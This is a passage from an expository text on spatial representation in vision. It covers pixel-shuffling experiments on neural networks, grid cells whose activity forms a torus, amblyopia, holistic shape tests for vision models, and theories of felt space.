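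Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, recovered the positions of shuffled pixels from even fewer images. They used artificial black-and-white pictures of overlapping disks, each with 2,500 pixels. With 157 pictures, the distances between recovered positions correlated at more than 0.9 with the true distances. So few pictures give unreliable correlation estimates for most of the three million pairs of pixels, but a few strong correlations between each pixel and its neighbours were enough to recover the arrangement. The arrangement learned from disks also unscrambled photographs of landscapes, faces and animals.

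Le Roux and colleagues had set their algorithm to arrange the pixels in two dimensions, while Rahman and Nemenman inferred the number of dimensions from the data. The fit improved greatly from one dimension to two, and with more than two it depended heavily on the algorithm's settings.

Both experiments show that the signals contain enough information to recover the layout. However, the researchers extracted the layout themselves, as they do with a successful probe, so a brain or a trained network may not extract it.

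### Which networks can learn the grid

The same kind of shuffle can test whether a network depends on a grid that its designer supplied. Reordering a fully connected layer's weights to match the shuffle leaves its output unchanged. When the initial weights are independent random numbers from the same distribution, the reordered weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones, so training should go equally well on average.

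A convolutional network can't absorb a fixed shuffle of its input pixels, because its filters combine adjacent pixels. Vision transformers are an intermediate case, because the matrix that turns a patch into a token can absorb a shuffle within patches, as long as it is the same in every patch. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) confirms this for a network that also divides images into patches but uses fully connected layers instead of attention. The network's learning curves with and without such a shuffle matched perfectly, even when the patches were also reordered. Shuffling pixels across the whole image reduced its accuracy by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a convolutional network.

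*Perceiver* (2021) introduces a transformer that takes each of an image's 50,176 pixels as a separate input, and compares it with other designs. The last row of the table comes from *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024). The figures are accuracies on ImageNet, and each network was tested on images with the same pixel order as its training images.

| Network | Position information | Original pixels | Shuffled pixels |
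|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | True coordinates | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Vision transformer | True coordinates | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Perceiver | True coordinates | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver | Learned vectors | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Vision transformer | Learned vectors | 82.8% | 57.6% |

In the first three rows, every pixel carried a code for its true coordinates, even after the shuffle. ResNet-50 still lost 34 points, so having coordinates in the input doesn't mean that a network can use them well. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shuffling hurts vision transformers partly because they apply the same matrix to every patch. After a shuffle across the whole image, each patch contains a different mix of distant pixels, so a matrix that suits one patch doesn't suit another. *HiP* (2022) reports a similar loss for a version of the Perceiver that first processes pixels in groups, because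 shuffling puts neighbouring pixels in different groups.

Learned position vectors let a network tell its inputs apart but initially contain no information about which ones are neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers that received single pixels with such vectors. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories, a small model classified 86.4% correctly, compared with 83.7% for the same model with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Single pixels also gave smaller errors in estimating depth (0.72 against 0.80).

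Without position vectors, a transformer that receives single pixels would have only an unordered collection of colours, so this performance depends on the vectors. But the model may still have got information about the grid from its training data. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues altered the training pictures, in part by pasting a rectangle from one picture into another, which keeps neighbouring pixels together.

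High accuracy also doesn't prove that a network has learned the layout. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the position vectors from an ordinary vision transformer with 16-by-16 patches, its accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.2%. The vectors are better evidence, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are close together tend to have similar vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. They think this explains why position vectors designed for a two-dimensional grid brought no improvement.

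Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, checked that such order comes from the data. They cut CIFAR-100 pictures into blocks, as small as 2 by 2 pixels, and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every picture. Convolutional networks did worse on these pictures when the blocks were small, while a vision transformer with 2-by-2 patches did as well as before. The transformer's result follows from its design, since neither attention nor the random initial position vectors favour any order, so the vectors it learned are more informative. Positions with similar vectors were scattered across the shuffled picture but formed compact neighbourhoods once the researchers undid the shuffle, so the model had learned which blocks were neighbours in the original pictures. Jelassi and colleagues illustrate this with a few positions and give no overall score.

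They also found a case where no such order appeared. They filled every patch with independent random numbers and computed each label from fixed groups of patches. A small transformer learned to predict the labels, but the similarities between its position vectors didn't reflect the groups. This fits Koenderink's requirement that neighbouring signals be correlated. The model might still have encoded the groups in another way, because attention compares position vectors through a learned matrix, not just by their similarity.

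Trained classifiers do use the positions that such vectors supply, as Mannes and colleagues showed by swapping position features between patches.

### Wiring, growth and movement

A neuron's location can have effects even if nothing in the brain detects it. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so location influences which signals a neuron receives. Le Roux and colleagues point out that such wiring is useful because a system that can combine only a few inputs at a time should choose inputs that depend on one another, and in images these are neighbours. Location matters only through its effects on connections and timing, so if someone moved a neuron but kept both the same, the rest of the brain would work as before. Similarly, the filter in a convolutional network determines which units interact, regardless of where the computer stores their values.

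Connections to movement can also make a signal's origin matter. Koenderink describes a simpler animal with an eyespot and a propelling hair on each side. If each eyespot drives the hair on its own side, light from the left makes the left hair beat harder, and the animal turns right, away from the light. With crossed connections, it turns towards the light. This animal computes no correlations, yet its behaviour depends on which eyespot the light reaches. Usable order can therefore come from something other than relations among sensory signals, so the last step of the argument for local sign is too strong.

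Growth can provide some spatial order before experience does, although Koenderink holds that people learn spatial discrimination from experience. Chemical gradients guide growing nerve fibres into a rough map. If neurons combine the fibres that arrive near them, growth alone can produce cells like D and E, which receive signals from neighbouring eyespots.

Correlations also leave a layout's orientation and scale undetermined. The table for the three-eyespot animal fits the order R–Q–P as well as P–Q–R. Le Roux and colleagues had to rotate, mirror and rescale their recovered layouts before comparing them with the original grid. A system also couldn't tell apart two places whose signals always vary together. Koenderink cites Hermann von Helmholtz's explanation of why people with toothache often can't tell whether the pain is in the upper or lower jaw: chewing stimulates opposite teeth at the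 same time, so the brain has little opportunity to learn the difference.

Movement can settle some questions that correlations leave open. When the eyes turn to the right, the image shifts across the retina in a particular direction, by an amount that depends on the size of the turn. Linking these shifts to the movements determines which way round the layout is, at least for the purpose of moving the eyes. Helmholtz also proposed that eye movements work like a portable yardstick. If one movement carries three points of the image from retinal locations A, B and C to P, Q and R, triangles ABC and PQR must have the same size and shape.

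Koenderink notes that this works only in part, because the eye can't rotate freely around its line of sight. The direction of gaze determines the eye's whole orientation. Eye movements can therefore establish whether directions at different places are parallel, but they don't provide a complete measure of distance.

### Scrambled vision in amblyopia

Amblyopia is a developmental condition in which the brain comes to favour one eye, usually because the eyes were misaligned or unequally focused in early childhood. *Rethinking perceptual distortions in amblyopia* (2026) reports that it affects about 3% to 5% of children. Koenderink discusses a patient, described by R. Hess in 1982, whose amblyopic eye was almost useless for reading a letter chart but did as well as the other eye on tests of transmitting fine patterns. The visual field looked scrambled through that eye, as if the patient had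 all the pieces of a puzzle but couldn't put them together. Koenderink concludes that the eye lacked only local sign.

The case supports the idea that detailed signals can reach the brain without the person being able to see how they are arranged. It doesn't show that the arrangement normally comes from correlations, since faulty growth of the connections could also scramble the signals. A fixed scramble is even a problem for the correlation theory, because correlations should allow the brain to undo it. Koenderink answers that a system must be able to establish the correlations through experience, and that this fails under certain conditions. If the brain suppresses an eye's signals during childhood, that eye may never provide the necessary experience.

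Goulet and Farivar (2026), in *Neurophysiological basis for visual distortions in amblyopia*, report that about 67% of people with amblyopia see distortions in simple test patterns. Straight stripes may look wavy, broken or tilted, and dots may seem displaced. Some people with nearly normal acuity still have severe distortions, and more than half of treated patients have substantial ones despite improved acuity. This is broader evidence than Hess's single case that a person can see detail well and still misperceive its arrangement.

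Researchers disagree about the cause. Goulet and Farivar review several explanations:

- The connections from the amblyopic eye to V1 are disordered (neural scrambling).
- Too few neurons in V1 represent the fine detail that the eye sees.
- V1 compensates for weak signals by combining them over too large an area.
- V1's map is largely normal, but later stages misjudge positions because the signals are noisy.

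If the last explanation is right, a person can see things in the wrong places even with an orderly map in V1, which would be consistent with Lotze's warning. Goulet and Farivar object that this explanation doesn't easily account for wavy or broken lines. They propose that V1 encodes local features with slight errors, which later visual areas amplify.

It is also unclear whether the scrambling is fixed. Zhu and Baldwin (2026), in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, point out that researchers could map a fixed scramble and perhaps reverse it, but one that changes from moment to moment would be much harder to correct. *Visuomotor Behaviour in Amblyopia* (2019) reports that people who locate objects with an amblyopic eye make consistent errors and are less precise. A fixed displacement would explain the consistent errors but not the loss of precision.

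Zhu and Baldwin also tested people with letters whose small elements they had displaced at random. When the displacement was large, people identified the letters as efficiently with an amblyopic eye as with the other eye, but the letters they confused differed between the two eyes. This suggests that the amblyopic eye's signals lead to a differently organised representation, perhaps because of scrambling.

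Eye movements may reduce the effects of a fixed scramble. Even when someone looks steadily at a letter, tiny eye movements keep shifting it across the retina, so the scramble distorts it differently from moment to moment. People with amblyopia make larger movements of this kind, and Zhu and Baldwin cite a finding that reducing these movements to a normal size makes acuity worse.

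## How the question differs for biological perception

When someone with amblyopia describes straight stripes as wavy, researchers learn how the stripes look to that person without choosing a measure of distance between neural responses. Researchers have no comparable evidence for vision models. They can record and alter a model's activations far more easily than a brain's, but nothing beyond the activations and outputs determines what the model's space "looks like".

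### What researchers can measure

In a model, researchers can record every unit, repeat an image under identical conditions, or change a single activation and then run the rest of the network. The hard part is deciding which relations among the activations count, the problem raised in Newman's objection.

Even the largest recordings from mammals capture only a small fraction of the brain's neurons, and a brain is never in exactly the same state twice. But behaviour provides an independent check. If a person can't tell two positions apart, the difference is lost for that task, even if their neurons encode it. If they can, but the recorded neurons respond identically, the information must lie in something the researchers didn't record.

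Models also have behavior to study, such as a classifier's labels or a vision-language model's description of a picture. This behavior is an imperfect guide to their activations. InternVL3.5's answers about a truck's blinker amounted to guesses, although its final layer contained the answer. Human reports have a similar limit. Some people with damage to V1 can point to lights that they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Perception researchers therefore compare discriminations, reports and actions instead of relying on only one.

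### Grid cells and the doughnut

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals keep track of where they are. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Grid cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but the patterns are shifted relative to each other. Many neuroscientists consider these cells part of a cognitive map, an internal representation of the layout of the animal's surroundings.

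The pattern repeats in rhombus-shaped tiles, so a rat that leaves one tile through the right edge enters an identical tile through the left edge. The same holds for the other pair of edges. Gluing the opposite edges of a rhombus together makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A module's activity should therefore lie on a torus, even though the rat walks on a flat floor.

Testing this takes many cells from one module at once. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and found six modules. Their main analysis used between 65 and 149 grid cells from each:

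1. Treat the cells' firing rates at each moment as one point.
2. Reduce the points to the six directions along which they vary most.
3. Use persistent cohomology, which gives the same bars as persistent homology, to record how long each piece, loop and cavity lasts.
4. Repeat the analysis on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, in which the cells' spike times no longer match up.

In all six modules, one piece, two loops and one cavity lasted longer than any feature of the shuffled data. These are the Betti numbers of a torus. Other shapes can have the same numbers, but the two loops also supplied coordinates, which gave further evidence for a torus. Gardner and colleagues used these coordinates to compute two angles for each moment, and the vast majority of cells fired at a single place on the torus.

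The torus also stayed the same when the surroundings changed. The rats searched for food in a square box and on a raised track shaped like a wheel with four spokes. The track distorted the hexagonal patterns, but each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus. On average, a cell's places in the two settings were 31.5° apart, compared with 135.8° for randomly paired cells.

The rats then slept in a box with high, opaque walls. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One of the two modules that lacked it in slow-wave sleep showed it when the analysis included only cells that fire in bursts. The other never showed it during sleep, perhaps because the recording contained only 72 of its cells.

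The torus can't be a copy of the visual input or of the floor. A torus has two loops and a cavity, whereas the square floor has neither, and the wheel-shaped track has four loops, one around each gap between the spokes, but no cavity. The torus also persists during sleep, when the rat isn't looking at anything. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the network hold the activity on the torus, although signals from outside may also contribute.

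The module does preserve nearness. A small step by the rat moves the activity a small distance across the torus. But the map from floor to torus is not one-to-one, because places a full period apart share the same activity. Several modules with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity. If one module's activity repeats every 3 metres along a corridor and another's every 4, places 1 and 4 metres from the door produce the same activity in the first module but different activity in the second. The combined activity repeats only every 12 metres.

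In five modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did. That comparison favours the torus somewhat, because the researchers derived the torus positions from the neurons' own activity, which also reflects fluctuations unrelated to where the rat is. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in this kind of analysis. Shifting spikes by about a tenth of a second had little effect on the torus.

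*Hexagons all the way down*, a theoretical study, treats grid cells as a conformal isometric map, in which short steps of equal length change the population's activity by equal amounts in every direction. It models each cell's firing as the sum of three waves, which describes ideal grid cells. Walls and landmarks distort the firing patterns of real ones, so the study doesn't show that real grid cells preserve distances.

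In the visual cortex, the topology of the activity also differs from that of the image. Lin and Kriegeskorte cite a finding that V1's activity patterns form a sphere-like shape, whose two dimensions may be the orientation and fineness of a visual pattern. Although V1 is retinotopic, this shape doesn't represent places in the visual field.

Vision-language models have done poorly on one test of cognitive maps. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), sixteen models were shown a layout of objects and had to pick it out, seen from a new viewpoint, from among three wrong layouts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were right in 25.5% of trials in four versions of the test, and in 12.9% when the objects differed in shape but not in colour. A human observer did far better in every version.

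### The arrangement of parts

People recognise many objects by how their parts fit together. Around 2022, the usual finding was that neural networks did not. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this by flipping the lower half of silhouettes from left to right and rejoining it to the upper half. The resulting images, which the researchers called "Frankensteins" according to York University, keep nearly all the local features but put them in the wrong arrangement. They confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. The study's accompanying data, in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022), also include whole and fragmented silhouettes.

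The test doesn't work on symmetric shapes, because flipping half of one changes nothing. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) adds that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Its own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which show, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produced the patches by working towards both animals at once.

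A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine possible animals, random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored the arrangement completely would give both pictures the same label and score 0%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs:

| Model | Trained on | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base size | Images with captions | 77.8% |
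| EVA-CLIP, giant size | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, base size | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| Vision transformer, rotary encoding | Labelled images | 51.4% |
| Vision transformer, learned position vectors | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNets | Labelled images | 1.4–5.5% |

The people in the study saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by random noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models scored close to the human participants, so the older conclusion that neural networks can't use arrangement no longer holds in general. You can't tell from a model's usual test score whether it can use arrangement, because SigLIP and the vision transformer with learned position vectors are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

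As a control, the task was also given to BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each respond to a part of the image at most 33 pixels wide. They could in principle use the seams where patches meet, but they scored close to chance, so the seams alone are not enough to solve the task. On ordinary photographs, the same networks were right 41% to 61% of the time.

To find out how the better models score well, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in a middle layer of DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but changed little when those nearby patches were blocked and the distant ones kept. In the table, a vision transformer trained on labels scores more than twice as high with rotary encoding as without it, though the two models may also differ in training.

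Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) later linked this ability to preserved layout in *When Models See Wholes*. They separated the positional part of the activations from the part that represents content. In models that do well on anagrams, the positional part kept its geometry into deeper layers, while the content part included more and more information from surrounding patches. Removing the influence of surrounding patches from the middle layers destroyed these models' better scores, but the comparison between models doesn't show that keeping the positional geometry causes those scores.

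Results on incomplete outlines have changed in the same direction. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), people recognised half of the objects when only 35% of the outline's pieces remained. Most models were barely above chance, even with a newly trained readout, but GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, was almost indistinguishable from people. Models with more training data gained more from pieces that showed the direction of the outline than from plain dots.

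In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity structure of quadrilaterals in people and neural networks. People searched for the odd shape out, and pairs that made this easy counted as dissimilar. The best networks' distances correlated with these dissimilarities at close to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides. Given the reliability of the human data, the highest possible correlation was 0.99. The amount of training data also stood out, as every network trained on the largest data set did better than the property model and every network trained on the smallest did worse.

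The figure of 0.9 is somewhat optimistic. The researchers used the layer of each network that best matched the human data, and eleven shapes give only 55 pairs. In another task, the networks did worse than people at matching photographs with abstract drawings, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle.

A model can also match human accuracy without making the same judgments as people. For example, it may correctly separate two groups of dots that people would see as one. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores 45 models on how closely their responses agree with people's in four visual grouping tasks. The newer *GestaltBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can find animals built from typed symbols or scattered fragments of outline, and figures hidden in fields of coloured dots.

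### Holes and connectedness

Rearranging a shape's parts changes its geometry, but a shape can also change its topology, for instance by gaining a hole. In 1982 the psychologist Lin Chen flashed pairs of figures for a few milliseconds and asked people whether they were the same. People told a disk from a ring more reliably than from a square or a triangle, although by many ordinary measures a disk is more similar to a ring than to a square. Chen proposed that vision detects connectedness and holes before the details of shape.

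Other psychologists objected that a ring and a disk differ in more than topology. For example, a ring reflects less light than a disk of the same outer size, so people might detect the difference in brightness. Chen's later experiments replaced the disk with an S-shaped figure that has no hole but about the same area as the ring. This makes brightness a less likely explanation, but no two figures can differ in topology alone, since their edges must differ too.

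Researchers have studied connectedness in artificial networks for even longer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple network that only adds up evidence from small parts of an image cannot decide whether a figure is connected. If a long, winding line has a gap, the area around the gap may not show whether another route joins the two ends. The proof doesn't apply to networks that combine distant parts over several layers, as vision transformers do. The anagram scores don't settle how well such networks detect holes, because the two pictures in a pair differ in much more than their topology.

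Detecting a hole in a picture is also different from having a hole in activation space. A single unit that is on for rings and off for disks can detect the hole, but its activations are just two points and form no loop. The activations for a set of solid disks in different colours of the rainbow can form a ring, even though none of the disks has a hole. Chen's experiments concern the topology of the figure rather than that of a set of responses, which a layer's Betti numbers describe.

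### Movement as a test of spatial relations

An animal can move to find out how things are arranged. If the lamp post and the church tower that touch in a photograph stand 10 and 510 metres away, a sideways step of 10 centimetres shifts the lamp post by about 0.57° and the tower by about 0.01°, so the two separate in the animal's view. In general, a step of length t shifts a point at depth Z by about ft/Z in the image, where f is the camera constant from the section on scene layout.

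The formula also shows that doubling the step and all the distances would leave the images unchanged. A passive viewer, such as someone watching a film, can therefore work out that the tower is 51 times as far away as the lamp post, but can't work out either distance without some other clue to size. An animal that senses the length of its own step can work out both.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that movement matters for learning too. They let pairs of kittens see only while attached to a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so that both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walking kittens used vision normally to place their paws and avoid a drop, but the passengers did so only after a few days of free movement. Since the passengers had nothing to gain from watching closely, a lack of attention may explain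 part of the difference.

Sensorimotor contingency theories, which Yin and colleagues cite as background to their study of ten models, hold that perceiving involves knowing how the input would change with one's actions. On this view, the order of places on the retina depends partly on how eye movements change the image, so movement can settle questions that correlations between signals leave open.

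Grid cells combine information from vision and from the animal's own movement. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that grid cell activity formed a torus in mice that ran on a wheel, with their heads held still, in front of a virtual track. The activity on the torus was clearly related to the mice's movement, which suggests that the cells add up movements to estimate position. When the experimenters changed the scene's contrast or how far it moved per turn of the wheel, the torus remained, but its alignment with the virtual track changed.

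Most image encoders have nothing like this. CLIP and DINOv2, for example, learn from still photographs. Cropping a photograph in two ways imitates a shift of gaze, but the encoder neither chooses the crops nor receives a signal describing them.

The contrast is weaker for models trained on video. *Computational origins of shape perception* starts with untrained networks, which group objects by colour and not by shape. It then trains them on video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, so that they give similar activations to images recorded within about 300 milliseconds of each other. Like the kitten in the gondola, the networks receive a sequence of images that depends on someone else's movement. The sequence contains information about that movement, even though the networks receive no direct signal of it.

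Models that control robots come closest to the animal's situation because their outputs change their next input. Many of them learn from recorded demonstrations and don't see the results of their own movements while learning, whereas those that learn by trial and error do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model trained by trial and error uses the arrangement of a scene to choose movements. Yin and colleagues found little sign of such use in the frozen video and 3D models they tested when the probe had to produce a movement itself.

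### Comparing brains with models

Researchers can use brain scans to test whether models and people have the same similarity structure. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used high-resolution scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and compared each region's distance table across people and with the tables of 37 vision and language models. The language models received captions instead of the photographs.

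People's tables agreed most in three groups of regions: the early visual cortex, a group on the underside of the brain that responds to the layout and setting of a scene, and a group towards the side that responds to people and animals. Vision models matched all three. Their early layers fitted the early visual cortex best, and their deepest layers fitted the regions for people and animals. Language models matched mainly the third group, where they did better than the vision models.

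Across brain regions, agreement between people almost completely predicted agreement with vision models (R² = 0.94). Part of this relationship must come from noise, because a region with unreliable signals will correlate poorly with everything, including the same region in another person. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that regions where people agreed more also had more reliable signals. In two other sets of scans, the same regions stood out, but the full division into two routes appeared only with photographs rich in scenes and social content.

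The results establish that human brains and models trained on images group whole photographs of scenes in partly the same way. Two kitchens may produce similar responses in a brain region that registers the layout of rooms, but that similarity doesn't show that the region's activity preserves the spatial relation between the stove and the sink.

A match also doesn't show that the two systems use the information alike. A person may use a representation of a kitchen's layout to walk to the door, while a classifier whose representations of kitchens are the same distances apart only needs the label. The vision models in the comparison had learned from labels, captions or images alone, and a match across such different tasks can't identify one use. To show a common use, researchers would have to alter the corresponding activity in both systems and find corresponding changes in behaviour. The experiments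 that used a topographic model to plan brain stimulation in macaques attempted this, with mixed success.

### Whether felt space needs a matching structure

A person looking at a blank wall experiences it as extended in space. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi proposed an explanation based on integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the pattern of causes and effects within a physical system. They describe felt space as made of spots that overlap, contain one another and join into larger regions, and their account requires a matching structure in the brain. A sheet of neurons each connected to its neighbours, as in much of the visual cortex, has causal relations that fit together in the same way.

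Lotze's warning about maps doesn't refute this account, which depends on how neurons are connected, not on where they lie. The account holds that silent neurons contribute to experience through what they could cause, so it predicts that changing the connections between them should distort how space feels, even if their activity stays the same. A theory on which experience depends only on activity predicts no such change.

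Many philosophers and neuroscientists deny that a match is required. Their oldest reply is that a representation need not share the properties it represents. For example, a list of coordinates can describe a square without being square. On this view, a perceiver could experience space as extended because of what its brain states allow it to judge and do. Grid cells give this reply some support, since people don't feel they have returned to the same place whenever a grid-cell module's activity repeats. A defender of the account can answer that grid cells may not belong to the part of the brain that generates experience.

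Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a more specific objection in 2019. They argued that for any network with feedback, researchers can build one without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time. Integrated information theory assigns experience to the first and none to the second, but both would produce the same reports and actions, so no behavioural test could confirm the difference. Supporters reply that researchers can test the theory on people, whose reports they already trust, and then apply it to other systems.

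For a vision model, the disagreement changes which evidence is relevant. If experience depends on judgments and actions, the relevant evidence is the model's activations and their effects. If Haun and Tononi are right, the activations are irrelevant, because the theory applies to the causal connections of the chips that run the model, and these can stay the same when the software changes from a vision transformer to a spreadsheet.
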